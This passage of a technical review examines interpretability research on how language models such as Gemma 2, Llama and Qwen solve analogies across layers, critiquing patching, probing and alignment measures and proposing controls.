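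The repair experiments avoid this problem because they change the analogy itself or the model's computation. For three relations ("official language of", "author of" and "composer of"), the researchers took the failures and replaced the first pair with one from an analogy that the model had solved. In the cases that still failed, they copied the hidden state of the second entity ("Jane Austen" in the example) into the position of "as". The percentages below are the shares of failures that became correct:

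| Repair | Gemma-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| New first pair (share of all failures) | 38.4% | 35.6% | 32.3% |
| Patch into "as" (share of remaining failures) | 38.1% | 30.5% | 25.9% |
| Both steps (share of all failures) | 61.9% | 55.3% | 49.8% |

Lee and colleagues infer that models fail either because they don't extract the relation from the first pair or because they extract it but don't pass it on. The patch worked best when it took a state from the early or middle layers of the second entity and inserted it into an early layer of "as". The information then had many layers left in which to reach later positions, which suggests that it arrived too late in the original run.

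The size of the repair is less certain because the researchers tried every combination of source and target layer and report the one with the highest gain. Llama-2-13B has 40 layers, so there are 1,600 combinations. If each truly repaired 20% of 200 failures and the results were independent, the best would reach nearly 30% by chance. The real inflation is probably smaller because neighbouring layers give similar results. Choosing the layers on half of the failures and measuring the gain on the other half would remove this inflation.

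Replacing the first pair also needs a baseline. These cases all failed originally, so almost any change to the prompt would make some of them succeed. Comparing the results with those for first pairs taken from other failures would show how much the quality of the pair matters.

### Heads that turn tokens into variables

Word analogies mix relational reasoning with knowledge about books and languages. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for that knowledge by using random words in an ABA or ABB pattern. A prompt with the ABA rule might read "sun tree sun, cup fish cup, door lamp", and the model should continue with "door". Llama3-70B was right 95% of the time.

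They propose that three kinds of attention head work one after another:

1. **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, replace a word with its role. At the second "cup", such a head finds the matching word earlier in the same example and records that this item plays the role A.
2. **Symbolic induction heads**, in intermediate layers, continue the pattern over roles. At the end of the prompt, they predict that the next item is an A.
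3. **Retrieval heads**, in later layers, find the word that plays A in the unfinished example and copy it to the output.

To find the first two kinds, the researchers patched between prompts built from the same words. Shortened to one example each, a pair looks like this:

| Prompt | Example | Unfinished example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | cup fish cup | door lamp | door |
| ABB | fish cup cup | lamp door | door |

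The correct answer to both prompts is "door", so a head that carried only that word from one run to the other would change nothing. If a patch carries the ABB rule into the ABA prompt, the model should answer "lamp", which is wrong in both. The example also ends with the same word in both prompts, so a patch at that position can't work just by changing the input word.

The causal score measures how far a patch moves the model towards the expected answer. If y is the original answer, y* is the expected new one and f gives their logits, then

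$$s = \big(f_{\text{patched}}(y^*) - f_{\text{patched}}(y)\big) - \big(f_{\text{original}}(y^*) - f_{\text{original}}(y)\big)$$

Suppose "door" has a logit of 10 and "lamp" has 6. If a patch changes these to 9 and 8, the score is (8 − 9) − (6 − 10) = 3, even though the model still answers "door". A high score therefore shows that a head pushes the logits in the predicted direction, but the head may be too weak to change the answer alone.

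Yang and colleagues averaged this score over 20 prompts that the model had answered correctly. Patching the rule had an effect in early layers at the last item of each example, and in intermediate layers at the end of the prompt. For retrieval heads, they used two prompts that had the same rule but swapped the words of the unfinished example. This patch had an effect in still later layers, also at the end of the prompt. In each case, a fairly small set of heads accounted for most of the effect. The researchers plot the scores and describe the depths only as early, intermediate and later.

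The heads' attention fits the proposed roles. The abstraction heads attend from the third item to the first under ABA and to the second under ABB. The retrieval heads attend from the end of the prompt to whichever word should come next. The outputs of the first two kinds of head cluster mainly by role but also keep some information about the particular words, so the variables aren't fully abstract.

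Removing the heads with the highest scores quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. In the control, which removed the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, it took removing almost all the heads in the model to get the same effect. This control is lenient because the lowest-scoring heads are the least likely to matter. Random heads from the same layers would have been a harder comparison.

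The published version of the study extends the analysis to 13 models from four families and adds letter-string and verbal analogies. It reports robust evidence for the three kinds of head in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, and weaker evidence in GPT-2.

In the ABA task, however, the item that plays A is always the first word of its example and the item that plays B is always the second, so each role has a fixed position. Yang and colleagues suggest that the abstraction heads carry relative position within an example. A model could therefore solve the task by matching positions, as in the same-place strategy for the main analogy prompt, without representing any relation more specific than "same word".

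A model trained from scratch on nearly the same task shows that the later steps can vary. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained 12-layer transformers with the settings of the smallest GPT-2. Patching identified three symbol abstraction heads in the first layer, with the same attention pattern as in Llama, but the model had no symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads. It stored the two words of the unfinished example in separate directions of the last position's hidden state. Later layers then rotated these directions, depending on the rule, to put the correct word where the output step could read it.

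The evidence for the rotation is weaker than the evidence for the abstraction heads, because Li and Webb patched the heads but not the rotation. They infer the rotation from PCA plots and from linear decoders, which recovered a word's role from early layers and the correct answer from later ones.

They also measured how much the model relied on roles. At the third item of the example, they subtracted the average hidden state for role A and added the average for role B, or the reverse. The "flip rate" is how often the model then gave the answer that the other rule requires. Models that had seen each word in only one role throughout training were almost always right on new prompts of the same kind, but their flip rate was near zero. When no word was tied to a role, the flip rate was 98%. So two models can answer equally well even if only one uses the role. The flip rate doesn't show which layers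 use the role, because the edit changes every layer at once.

### Function vectors and in-context tasks in Gemma 2

Symbolic induction heads resemble attention heads that researchers had already found in other tasks. When a prompt gives examples such as "France Paris, Japan Tokyo", a few heads at the last position produce outputs that together represent the task, in this case "name the capital". Todd and colleagues called the combined output a function vector. Inserting it into a prompt without useful examples can make the model perform the task.

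To measure a head's contribution, researchers shuffle the answers in the examples so that the examples no longer show the task. They then restore that head's output from an intact prompt and measure how much the probability of the correct answer recovers. Across the heads of Llama3-70B, Yang and colleagues found that this measure had a correlation of 0.82 with their causal score for symbolic induction, but only 0.13 with the standard test for ordinary induction heads. They conclude that symbolic induction heads are essentially the heads that produce function vectors, and that they differ from the heads that copy repeated text. Few heads score highly on either measure, so a small number of heads could account for most of the 0.82 correlation.

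A function vector specifies the task, and later layers still have to compute the answer. In Minegishi and colleagues' account, by contrast, adding the functor vector f to the vector for e3 directly gives the answer, the vector for e7. Showing that Gemma 2 has function vectors would therefore not support the equation $e_t \approx e_s + f$.

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson have proposed related "concept vectors" as a basis for analogical reasoning. Lee and colleagues group this work with research on function vectors. They object that these studies mostly detect vectors on simple tasks, without showing what the vectors represent or how a model uses them in harder problems.

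*Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) traced how function vectors form in the smaller Gemma 2 model, one of the two models in the analogy experiment. It used five tasks on which the model scored 88% to 100%: copying a word, capitalising it, changing a present-tense verb to the past tense, naming a country's capital, and naming an athlete's sport. Each prompt contained three or ten examples followed by a new item.

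The researchers treated each input, output and separator as a node, and attention from one node to another as an edge. To cut an edge, they replaced the information it carried with what it would have carried in a prompt of random words with the same separators. This keeps the prompt's layout intact, so a failure is less likely to come from damaged formatting than if they had blocked attention completely. They could then cut all but a few chosen edges and test whether those were enough for the task.

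They first kept only three kinds of edge: from each example's input to its output, from each output to the last position, and from the new item to the last position. The model then kept at least 85% of its normal accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60% on the capitalisation and capitals tasks. When they added edges from earlier examples to later ones, usually just from each example to the next, the model kept at least 90% of its normal accuracy on every task with ten examples. The same edges worked in the 9-billion and 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models.

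These experiments cut each edge in all layers at once. To find the depth of each step, Bakalova and colleagues estimated the importance of individual heads with a gradient-based method. Examples exchange information in the lower half of the network, up to about layer 13 of 26. Most of the edges that collect the results at the last position are in the middle and upper layers, and these edges include most of the heads that produce function vectors.

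The researchers also tested what kind of information the last position needs, by changing only what an edge carries. When they replaced an example's contribution with that of another valid example, such as a different country and its capital, the model still answered correctly. When they used mismatched pairs, such as France and London, it failed on four tasks and did well only on the athlete task, where the pattern "a person, then a sport" was apparently enough. In all five tasks, the edges to the last position carried information about the task, and any information they carried about particular words did not affect the answer.

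In the analogy prompt, even if the last position correctly represents "find the counterpart", it still has to get the digit 7 from the earlier text, because nothing in the model's weights connects e3 to e7. So Gemma 2 would also need something like the retrieval heads in Llama or the binding mechanisms that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found. When the researchers cut the edges that carry task information, the model often copied the new item or another word from the prompt. The wrong answer 6 in the less successful notations could be the same kind of failure.

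Another experiment shows that examples can change one another's meaning before the last position uses them. In the past-tense task, verbs such as "put" and "spread" don't change, so they also fit a copying task. When seven of the ten examples used such verbs, the full model was still right 95% of the time, but the circuit without exchange between examples was right only 56% of the time, down from 93% on ordinary prompts. Two explanations were tested. The ambiguous examples might take in information from the clear ones, or the clear ones might take in information about the ambiguous ones. Patching supported only the second, and this exchange lets the clear examples outweigh the ambiguous ones at the last position. Replacing the clear examples' contributions with ones from a prompt containing only clear verbs sharply reduced accuracy.

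### Relational matching in vision-language models

*Matching Object or Relation?* reports the most specific layer depths, although its tasks use images. The model sees two sample pictures with a made-up name and must choose which of two other pictures should get the same name. One repeats the samples' pattern, such as small-large-small, with new objects, while the other shows the samples' objects in a different pattern.

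The researchers compared the hidden states at the end of each picture. In early layers, the samples were most similar to the picture with the same objects. They became more similar to the picture with the same pattern at a relative depth (where 0 is the first layer and 1 the last) of about 0.45 in a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters and about 0.30 in one with 9 billion.

They also patched individual attention heads at the answer position. In all seven models tested this way, the head with the strongest effect in favour of the pattern was in the second half of the network, at relative depths from 0.51 to 0.97. The similarity comparison and the patching were done at different positions, so the depths of 0.30 and 0.97 don't necessarily contradict each other. The models may organise the pictures by pattern well before they use that information at the last position.

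The patching design in *Matching Object or Relation?* has a weakness that Yang and colleagues avoided. It copies activations from a run where the correct answer is B into one where it is A, so it can't distinguish a late head that carries only the chosen letter from one that carries the relation. However, zeroing the three strongest heads in two Gemma 4 models also lowered their accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles more than zeroing three random heads did. The answers to those puzzles are coloured grids, so the heads probably do more than carry a letter.

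In the same study, zeroing the strongest relational head in the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model reduced its choice of the matching pattern from 100% to 86.7%, and zeroing the top three reduced it to 50%, which is chance. With the same heads zeroed, the model returned to 100% when it wrote out its reasoning first. The model therefore needs these three heads to answer immediately, but it can solve the task without them.

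### Two tests for the symbol prompt

These methods would transfer easily to the main analogy prompt. A patching test could compare it with a version that swaps the labels in the first category and leaves the rest of the line unchanged:

```
Original:    <e1>a<e2>, <e1>b<e3>.
Relabelled:  <e1>b<e2>, <e1>a<e3>.
```

Relabelling changes the correct answer from 7 to 4. If the model answers both versions correctly, the researcher can copy the hidden states at the first mention of e3 from the relabelled run into the original, one layer at a time. These states can't contain the answer, because the second category comes later in the text. If the model switches to 4, they must carry the role of e3, and the range of layers where the patch works shows when the model uses that role. A failed patch would be less conclusive, because later positions could still attend directly to the original label b. Patching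 that label as well would prevent this.

A knockout could test whether the model needs alignment to find the counterpart. The researcher would block attention from every token in the second category's facts to the first category's facts, so that e7's representations in those facts couldn't take in information about e3. If the energy measured over the mentions in these facts no longer fell but the model still answered 7, the model wouldn't need that alignment.

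### The depths compared

The table includes the binding experiment by Gur-Arieh and colleagues because it used an instruction-tuned version of the smaller Gemma 2 model. Relative depth runs from 0 to 1. Where a study gives no layer numbers, the table uses the study's wording, so "intermediate" in one model may not match "middle" in another.

| Study | Model | Task | Method | What the intervention affects | Relative depth |
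|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Webb | Small transformer, trained from scratch | ABA or ABB pattern | Patching attention outputs | Role of the example's last item | First layer of 12 |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama3-70B | ABA or ABB pattern | Patching attention heads | Role of each example's last item | Early |
| | | | | Role of the next item, at the last position | Intermediate |
| | | | | Word to output, at the last position | Later |
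| Bakalova and colleagues | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | Five in-context tasks | Cutting edges, then a gradient estimate | Exchange between examples | 0 to 0.5 |
| | | | | Collection at the last position | Middle and upper |
| Gur-Arieh and colleagues | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | Retrieving a paired word | Patching the last position | Pointer to the answer | 0.62 to 0.69 |
| Lee and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | Word analogies | Attention knockout | Last token reading the second and third entities | Mid-upper |
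| *Matching Object or Relation?* | Seven vision-language models | Matching patterns in images | Patching attention heads | Strongest relational head, at the answer position | 0.51 to 0.97 |

The studies of pretrained models agree most on the order of events. Those that examine earlier positions find that these positions work out roles or task information in the lower layers, and that the last position collects the result in the middle or upper layers. Causal experiments by Yang and colleagues and by Bakalova and colleagues both show this order, in different tasks and models. The studies agree less about what the last position does at the end. It may retrieve a word, rotate its hidden state or carry out a task that a function vector specifies.

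This order suggests a plausible account of how Gemma 2 processes the symbol prompt. The model would assign roles to the facts about each category in roughly the first 13 layers, then look up the counterpart at the last position around layers 16 to 18. The logit lens would show the digit 7 only after that. But the energy falls somewhere between layers 7 and 21, which covers both steps, so the existing curves can't show whether the counterparts move together before, during or after the lookup.

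## Do analogies in ordinary language follow the same order of layers?

Analogies in ordinary language follow the same order only partly. When researchers use words and stories instead of symbols, relations usually become readable in the lower and middle layers, and the answer appears at the end of the prompt in the upper layers. The interventions also suggested this order. But the studies differ on where the step in between happens, when the two sides of the analogy become similar. Minegishi and colleagues place it late in the network, but it is in the middle according to the most careful measurement on stories.

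### Multiple-choice word analogies

Minegishi and colleagues repeated their two measurements on the 868 questions of E-KAR, using the larger Gemma 2 model. Each question gives a pair of words and asks which of several other pairs has the same relation. In an invented example, the given pair is "teacher : student", the correct option is "doctor : patient", and a wrong option is "doctor : hospital". At every layer, they computed the Dirichlet energy between the source pair and the correct option, and used the logit lens to read the probability of that option.

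The energy fell with depth before the probability rose in the later layers. This order is clearer than it was for the symbol prompt, where the two changes were reported to coincide. We would expect this order if alignment helped the model choose.

However, as with the symbol prompt, the researchers don't compare the correct pairs with mismatched ones. They describe taking hidden states for all the options but report the energy only for the correct one. If "doctor : hospital" moves towards "teacher : student" just as much as "doctor : patient" does, the fall in energy has nothing to do with the analogy. Dividing the energy for the correct option by the average for the wrong ones would give the equivalent of R, the ratio proposed for the symbol prompt. Separately plotting the questions that the model got wrong would also help, but the researchers don't report its accuracy.

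It is also unclear which vectors the energy compares. It could compare "teacher" with "doctor" and "student" with "patient", or one averaged vector per pair. Averaging would lose much of the information about which word came first, which matters because "patient : doctor" is a bad match for "teacher : student".

The late rise in probability may partly reflect the format. If the model answers with a label such as "B", the lens can detect its choice only once the model has converted that choice into the label, which could be several layers after it chose a pair. This explanation is plausible because the linear probe, which the researchers probably trained on these same questions, rose earlier than the lens.

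### Can a probe recognise an analogous story?

Besides the word analogies described in the previous section, Lee and colleagues studied analogies between stories. For example, "missing a train but encountering a dear friend" is analogous to "getting injured but coming back stronger", although the two share almost no words. The researchers used 360 questions from the StoryAnalogy dataset. Each question has a source story, an analogous target story and a distractor story that shares many nouns with the source.

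Each model answered every question twice, with the two options in opposite orders, and an answer counted as correct only if the model chose the target both times. Random guessing would score 25%, and always choosing the first option would score zero. The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B scored 61%, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct 55% and Llama-2-13B-chat 42%.

For the probing experiment, the researchers gave the model a source story followed by either its target or its distractor. They recorded the output of every attention head at the last token and trained a linear classifier to tell which of the two had come second. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 48 layers, accuracy was above chance from fairly early layers on and averaged 82.9% in layers 20 to 30. In the Llama model, the most accurate layers were somewhat earlier.

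The design can't establish Lee and colleagues' conclusion that the model represents analogical structure separately from lexical similarity, because distractors repeat nouns from the source and targets mostly don't. A probe could therefore label stories with few repeated words "analogous" without any information about what the stories have in common. Lee and colleagues removed the two random stories that the original dataset included with each question. Putting those back would be a good control, since a random story has little overlap with the source but isn't analogous to it. If the probe labeled random stories analogous, it would be detecting word overlap.

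McGovern and colleagues used a dataset that avoids this problem. Its stories illustrate proverbs, and two stories count as analogous if they illustrate the same one. Both the analogous stories and the wrong candidates include some that resemble the source story on the surface and some that don't, so word overlap is a poor guide. The probes ranked the candidates and scored only about 0.35, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Scores for individual layers ranged from 0.33 to 0.35, with no peak in the middle layers or elsewhere.

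This curve may be flat because the probes found almost nothing. The Llama models also scored 0.35 when asked to rate the candidates directly. In those ratings, the one-billion-parameter model ranked an analogous story above a wrong one 49% of the time and the eight-billion-parameter model 45% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. So if the probes had a similar mix of candidates, 0.35 is close to what guessing would score. The task is possible, since GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 0.82. The Llama models were also smaller than the Qwen model, so a larger open model might have shown a peak.

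In their other task, ranking passages from Augustine's sermons, probes did far better than direct questions, though the distance between passages could explain the probes' success. Probe scores rise from about 0.74 in the first layers to a peak of 0.93 to 0.94 around layers 8 and 9 of 16, a pattern that researchers often take as a sign of abstract processing. A middle-layer peak can therefore appear even when the probe may be detecting little more than a passage's position in the text. The passages do contain enough information to solve the task without relying on position, since GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.90 and 0.91 when asked directly with the candidates in random order.

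### Counting matches between two stories

Lee and colleagues also developed a measure that doesn't need a trained classifier, the Mutual Alignment Score (MAS). It counts how many tokens in two stories are each other's closest match. At a given layer, it works as follows:

1. Scale the hidden state of every token in both stories to length 1.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between each source token and each token in the other story.
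3. For each source token, find its most similar token in the other story.
4. Check whether that token's most similar source token is the one we started from. If so, count a mutual match.
5. Divide the number of mutual matches by the number of tokens in the shorter story.

Suppose the source is "water floods house" and the other story is "air fills lungs", with these made-up similarities:

| | air | fills | lungs |
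|---|---|---|---|
| **water** | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| **floods** | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| **house** | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

"Water" and "air" are each other's closest match, and so are "house" and "lungs". "Fills" is closest to "floods", but "floods" is closest to "air", so that pair doesn't count and the score is 2/3.

The researchers computed the MAS between the source and the target, then subtracted the MAS between the source and the distractor. When the model answered correctly, the difference was positive and largest in the middle layers. When it answered incorrectly, the distractor matched the source better than the target did in most layers, and the target led only slightly in the middle layers. In one example, "water" pairs with "air" and "house" with "lungs".

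This measure avoids several problems with the Dirichlet energy. It doesn't depend on vector length or require the researcher to specify in advance which tokens correspond, and subtracting the distractor's score removes changes that affect both stories equally. The middle-layer peak is therefore better evidence about alignment than the falling energy on E-KAR.

The MAS counts every mutual match, including a full stop that matches a full stop, so a high score doesn't mean that the right elements correspond. The group of incorrect answers also combines cases where the model chose the distractor both times, which show a real preference for it, with cases where the model changed its answer when the options swapped places, which don't.

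A bigger concern is that the correct and incorrect groups contain different questions. Some target stories may have wording closer to the source's, which would both raise the MAS and make the question easier. Lee and colleagues describe the target's lead in correct cases as consistent. If that lead already appears in the first few layers, where hidden states mostly reflect individual words, then differences in wording probably explain part of it. Subtracting the first layer's difference from the later ones would roughly correct for this.

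### Relations between words, and between pairs of words

*Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models* (Bogdan, 2025) is the clearest attempt to separate a relation from an analogy. Bogdan ran short phrases through the 28-layer Llama 3.2 3B and trained classifiers on each layer's activations. Properties of single objects, such as whether an apple is edible, were easiest to read in layers 2 to 7. Relations between two items, such as whether an animal would eat a certain food, were easiest to read in layers 8 to 12, peaking near layer 10.

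For analogies, he used fifty examples that he had generated with chatbots, such as "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken". He then made two kinds of invalid analogy:

- **Easy:** "Like a seed and a chicken, an egg and a tree." Both pairs are wrong, so checking either one is enough.
- **Hard:** "Like a seed and a tree, a chicken and an egg." Both pairs contain related things, but in opposite orders, so the classifier needs information about how the pairs compare.

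The hard version is a good test because recognising two related pairs isn't enough to pass it. Classifiers applied to the fourth word separated valid from invalid analogies best in layers 10 to 15, slightly deeper than for two-item relations.

Fifty analogies are too few to locate a peak precisely. Bogdan added three valid reorderings of each, but these contain the same four words, so they aren't independent examples. With fifty independent examples, an accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points. Comparisons between layers are more precise because they use the same texts. However, the two ranges overlap, and Bogdan calls the difference subtle.

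The two measurements were also taken at different words. At the fourth word, the first pair is several words back, and distance alone can make a signal peak in deeper layers. When Bogdan added about 100 words of filler after the phrases and measured at the last filler word, the same information peaked in deeper layers. Putting the filler before the phrase had almost no effect. So distance from the first pair could explain at least part of the later peak for analogies.

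The difference disappeared in a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers. There, two-item relations and analogies both peaked twice, in layers 12 to 16 and 25 to 33. Bogdan offers a few tentative explanations but doesn't test them, so we can't say that the larger model encodes relations at one depth and compares them at another.

Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, used far more examples but studied only relations between two words. They took 1,000 pairs each of synonyms, antonyms, words paired with a more general term (dog, animal) and words paired with a more specific term (dog, beagle), along with 1,000 unrelated pairs. They put each pair into three simple sentences, trained probes to identify the relation, and tested the probes on words that weren't in the training set. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes on the best layer reached 98% for antonyms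 and 74% for synonyms. The best layer varied between relations and models, with wide margins of error, and they found no specific "relation layer".

They nevertheless conclude that most of the signal is in the middle layers, partly because of a measure they call the centre of mass. If a_l is the probe's accuracy at layer l of L layers, numbered from 0, then

$$\text{CoM} = \frac{1}{L-1}\cdot\frac{\sum_l l\,a_l}{\sum_l a_l}$$

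This value was near 0.5 for every relation and model. It would be exactly 0.5 if accuracy were the same in every layer, and only about 0.52 if accuracy rose steadily from 80% in the first layer to 100% in the last. In Llama, the best layer was just 2 to 9 percentage points better than the average layer for the four relations, so a value near 0.5 mostly shows that accuracy varies little across layers.

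Their comparison with cosine similarity is more relevant to the Dirichlet energy. In the middle layers of GPT-2 and Llama, synonyms, antonyms and unrelated words all had nearly the same high similarity, although probes could identify the relations. The comparison isn't exact, because they measured similarity on words without the surrounding sentences, but it suggests that a model can encode a relation clearly while distances between words barely change. A flat energy through the middle layers of Gemma 2 therefore wouldn't mean that the model has yet to encode the relations.

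Distance also can't show the direction of a relation, since "dog" is as far from "animal" as "animal" is from "dog". When Diera and Scherp reversed the words and swapped the expected labels, the probes' accuracy in Llama fell from 89% to 65% for more specific terms and from 88% to 81% for more general ones, so the probes depended partly on word order. They also often worked best at a different layer after the reversal.

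Results from one model may not carry over to another. In *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models*, Shen, de Sousa and colleagues (2026) had models write analogies for a given sentence. They tested which parts of each model most affected the variety of its analogies, and found that these parts differed substantially between models, with no region consistently mattering most. Their task has many acceptable answers, so this result concerns which subjects the model picks more than how it matches roles. But together with the two peaks in the larger Llama model, it is a reason not to expect a fixed "analogy layer".

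### Adding vectors in ordinary sentences

Minegishi and colleagues propose that a model finds a counterpart by adding a fixed vector to the source. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, explain when this kind of addition should work. They start from the idea that a hidden state stores a sentence as a set of words bound to roles. For "the actor will see the chef", the hidden state at the full stop would be approximately

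$$h \approx W\,\text{vec}\big(f_{\text{actor}}\otimes r_{\text{subj}} + f_{\text{see}}\otimes r_{\text{verb}} + f_{\text{chef}}\otimes r_{\text{obj}}\big) + b$$

Each f is a word vector and each r is a role vector. The symbol ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, so "actor" as the subject has a different representation from "actor" as the object. The rest of the formula flattens the result into a vector and maps it into the model's hidden space.

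If we replace "actor" with "linguist", the verb, the object and b cancel, and the change is

$$W\,\text{vec}\big((f_{\text{linguist}}-f_{\text{actor}})\otimes r_{\text{subj}}\big)$$

This doesn't depend on the rest of the sentence, so the same vector should turn "the actor will see the student" into "the linguist will see the student".

In ModernBERT, a model that produces sentence embeddings, the vector changes for matching substitutions had an average cosine similarity of 0.89. The formula explained more than 90% of the variance in the embedding models' vectors and more than 60% in three language models (Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B). Analogies built from the fitted formula worked at least as well as those built from the models' own vectors. The analogy test uses one hidden state per sentence, so it doesn't show how the results change from layer to layer.

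These analogies are simpler than the symbol prompt because the same word replaces the same word each time. In the symbol prompt, each source has a different counterpart. Suppose that the hidden state of each entity is a sum of a category vector c, a role vector ρ and a vector v for its digit. Then

$$h_{e7}-h_{e3} \approx (c_2+\rho_b+v_7)-(c_1+\rho_b+v_3) = (c_2-c_1)+(v_7-v_3)$$

The part c₂ − c₁ is the same for every pair of counterparts, so it could serve as the functor vector. The digit part differs from pair to pair, which makes the displacements differ. If later layers weakened the digit part, the displacements would become more alike and the energy would fall, as Minegishi and colleagues propose. But the energy would also fall if only the shared part, c₂ − c₁, shrank. The model also can't discard the digits everywhere, because it has to output 7.

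### Can a middle-layer peak and a late drop both be right?

Studies can find different layer orders without contradicting each other if they measure different events. In "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", the model can encode the relation "author of" at "Jane Austen". It can't compare anything with *1984* until that title appears, and it has to produce "George Orwell" from the last token. Every token passes through the same stack of layers, so each of these events can happen at a different depth, and a measurement at one position detects only what is present there.

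| What becomes readable | Where it is read | Study and model | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two items | Second item | Bogdan, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.29 to 0.43 |
| Whether two pairs match | Fourth item | Bogdan, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.36 to 0.54 |
| Analogous story or distractor | Last token of the two stories | Lee and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.42 to 0.63 |
| Stronger match with target than distractor | All story tokens | Lee and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Middle |
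| Closeness to the correct option | Words in both pairs | Minegishi and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B | Increases with depth |
| Correct option | Last token of the prompt | Minegishi and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B | Later layers |
| Answer to a word analogy | Last token of the prompt | Lee and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B | Upper layers |

The answer's late appearance fits this explanation well. When Lee and colleagues decoded the last token of word analogies, they found the answer mostly in the late layers, although they could read the relation in earlier layers at other positions. Zhang and McCoy saw a similar movement when a model had to restate a sentence in the passive. Patching worked on the subject in early layers and on the last token in late ones.

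The evidence that models encode relations before comparing them is weaker. It rests mainly on a small difference that Bogdan found in one model but not in the larger one.

A difference in position can't explain the disagreement about alignment, because the MAS and the Dirichlet energy both compare hidden states at the words that make up the analogy. The target's advantage in the MAS is largest in the middle layers and then shrinks, while the Dirichlet energy on E-KAR keeps falling with depth.

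The missing control is probably part of the reason. Hidden states that lead to similar next-token predictions converge in late layers. This would lower the energy between the source and the correct option, but it would affect the target and the distractor alike, so much of it would cancel out of the MAS difference. Vector length could also matter, because only the energy depends on it. Or stories and word pairs may really align at different depths.

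This would be easy to test because the two groups used almost the same model. Minegishi and colleagues ran E-KAR on the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and Lee and colleagues tested its instruction-tuned version on stories. Someone could run either version on E-KAR, scale the vectors to length 1, and compute the energy for every option. If the correct option's advantage over the wrong ones peaked in the middle layers while the correct option's energy kept falling, the late drop would be mostly general convergence. If the advantage kept growing until the last layers, word analogies would align later than stories do.

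## How do the signatures change over training in a small transformer?

In the small transformer that Minegishi and colleagues trained from scratch, the Dirichlet energy falls well before the model starts to solve analogies. Attention from the functor token to the source entity also tends to rise before then, while parallelism rises along with performance. The researchers interpret this sequence to mean that the two categories align and the model then adds a functor vector to the source.

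### The synthetic task

The task has two separate sets of entities with the same relations. The researchers draw a random label for every ordered pair of entities in the first category and give the corresponding pair in the second category the same label. Each training example is one short fact, in which every entity and every relation has its own token:

| Type of fact | What it contains | Example |
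|---|---|---|
| Atomic | Source, relation, target | e1 r12 e2 |
| Compositional | Source, two relations in a row, target | e1 r12 r23 e3 |
| Analogical | Source, functor, counterpart | e1 f e6 |

The model must predict the last token. By default, there are 20 entities (ten per category) and 10,000 possible labels, and the researchers hold out 10% of the compositional facts and 10% of the analogical facts for testing. For a held-out analogy such as "e3 f e7", the training data includes the relations of both entities but not the correspondence between them. The test input is only "e3 f", so any information about the two categories must come from the model's weights.

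The default transformer has one layer, one attention head and vectors of 128 numbers. Training uses no weight decay (a penalty that shrinks the weights). The results are averages over three random seeds.

Each default run tests only one analogy. The functor maps only from the first category to the second, so ten entities per category make ten analogical facts, and the test uses 10% of them. The answer is the only entity in the second category that never follows f in training. A model that had only memorised would still be unlikely to choose it by elimination, because training lowers its score after f.

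Another experiment gives better evidence that the relations matter. Elimination wouldn't depend on the labels in the second category, but performance on held-out analogies fell steadily as the researchers replaced more of those labels with random ones.

### Memorisation, then composition, then analogy

The model first fits the training facts, then answers held-out compositional questions, and only later solves held-out analogies. With more entities, analogy falls further behind composition. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that the relational structure becomes harder to learn as the categories grow.

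Analogical facts also become much rarer, which could produce the same delay. A category of n entities has n(n − 1)(n − 2) chains through three different entities, but only n analogical facts lead out of it. If the training set includes every chain from both categories except the held-out ones, and training samples every fact equally often, nine of the about 1,500 facts in the default set are analogical (0.6%), compared with 45 of about 217,000 with 100 entities (0.02%).

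The same problem affects a test that varied the number of categories. The researchers divided 100 entities into two, four or five categories and used a separate functor token for the mapping from the first category to each of the others. The model learned the analogies in every case, and fastest with five categories. The researchers attribute the faster learning to the smaller categories, but on the same assumptions analogical facts are also about ten times as common with five categories as with two. Showing the model each analogical fact more often, with everything else fixed, would separate the two explanations.

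Analogies are so rare in the default training facts that a model could get more than 99% of the facts right without learning any of the analogies. High overall training accuracy in the first stage therefore doesn't show that the model has memorised them.

### How the model could add the functor

For the input "e3 f", the model predicts the answer at the position of f. The residual stream there starts with f's own vector. Suppose the attention head puts weight α on the source and 1 − α on f, and copies both vectors unchanged. Attention then adds its output:

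$$f + \alpha\, e_s + (1-\alpha)\, f = \alpha\, e_s + (2-\alpha)\, f$$

When α is 0, the result is 2f whatever the source is, so the model gives every source the same answer. At 0.5, f still has three times the weight of e_s. At 1, the result is e_s + f, and the model predicts the counterpart if the counterpart's output vector best matches this sum. The real head transforms what it copies, and a feed-forward block follows it, so the actual computation may be more complicated.

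The addition also has to work for a pair that the model never saw in training. The shared labels suggest how it could. If the model answers atomic facts by addition too, the same relation vector r appears in both categories:

$$e_t \approx e_s + r \qquad\text{and}\qquad F(e_t) \approx F(e_s) + r$$

Subtracting the first from the second gives

$$F(e_t) - e_t \approx F(e_s) - e_s$$

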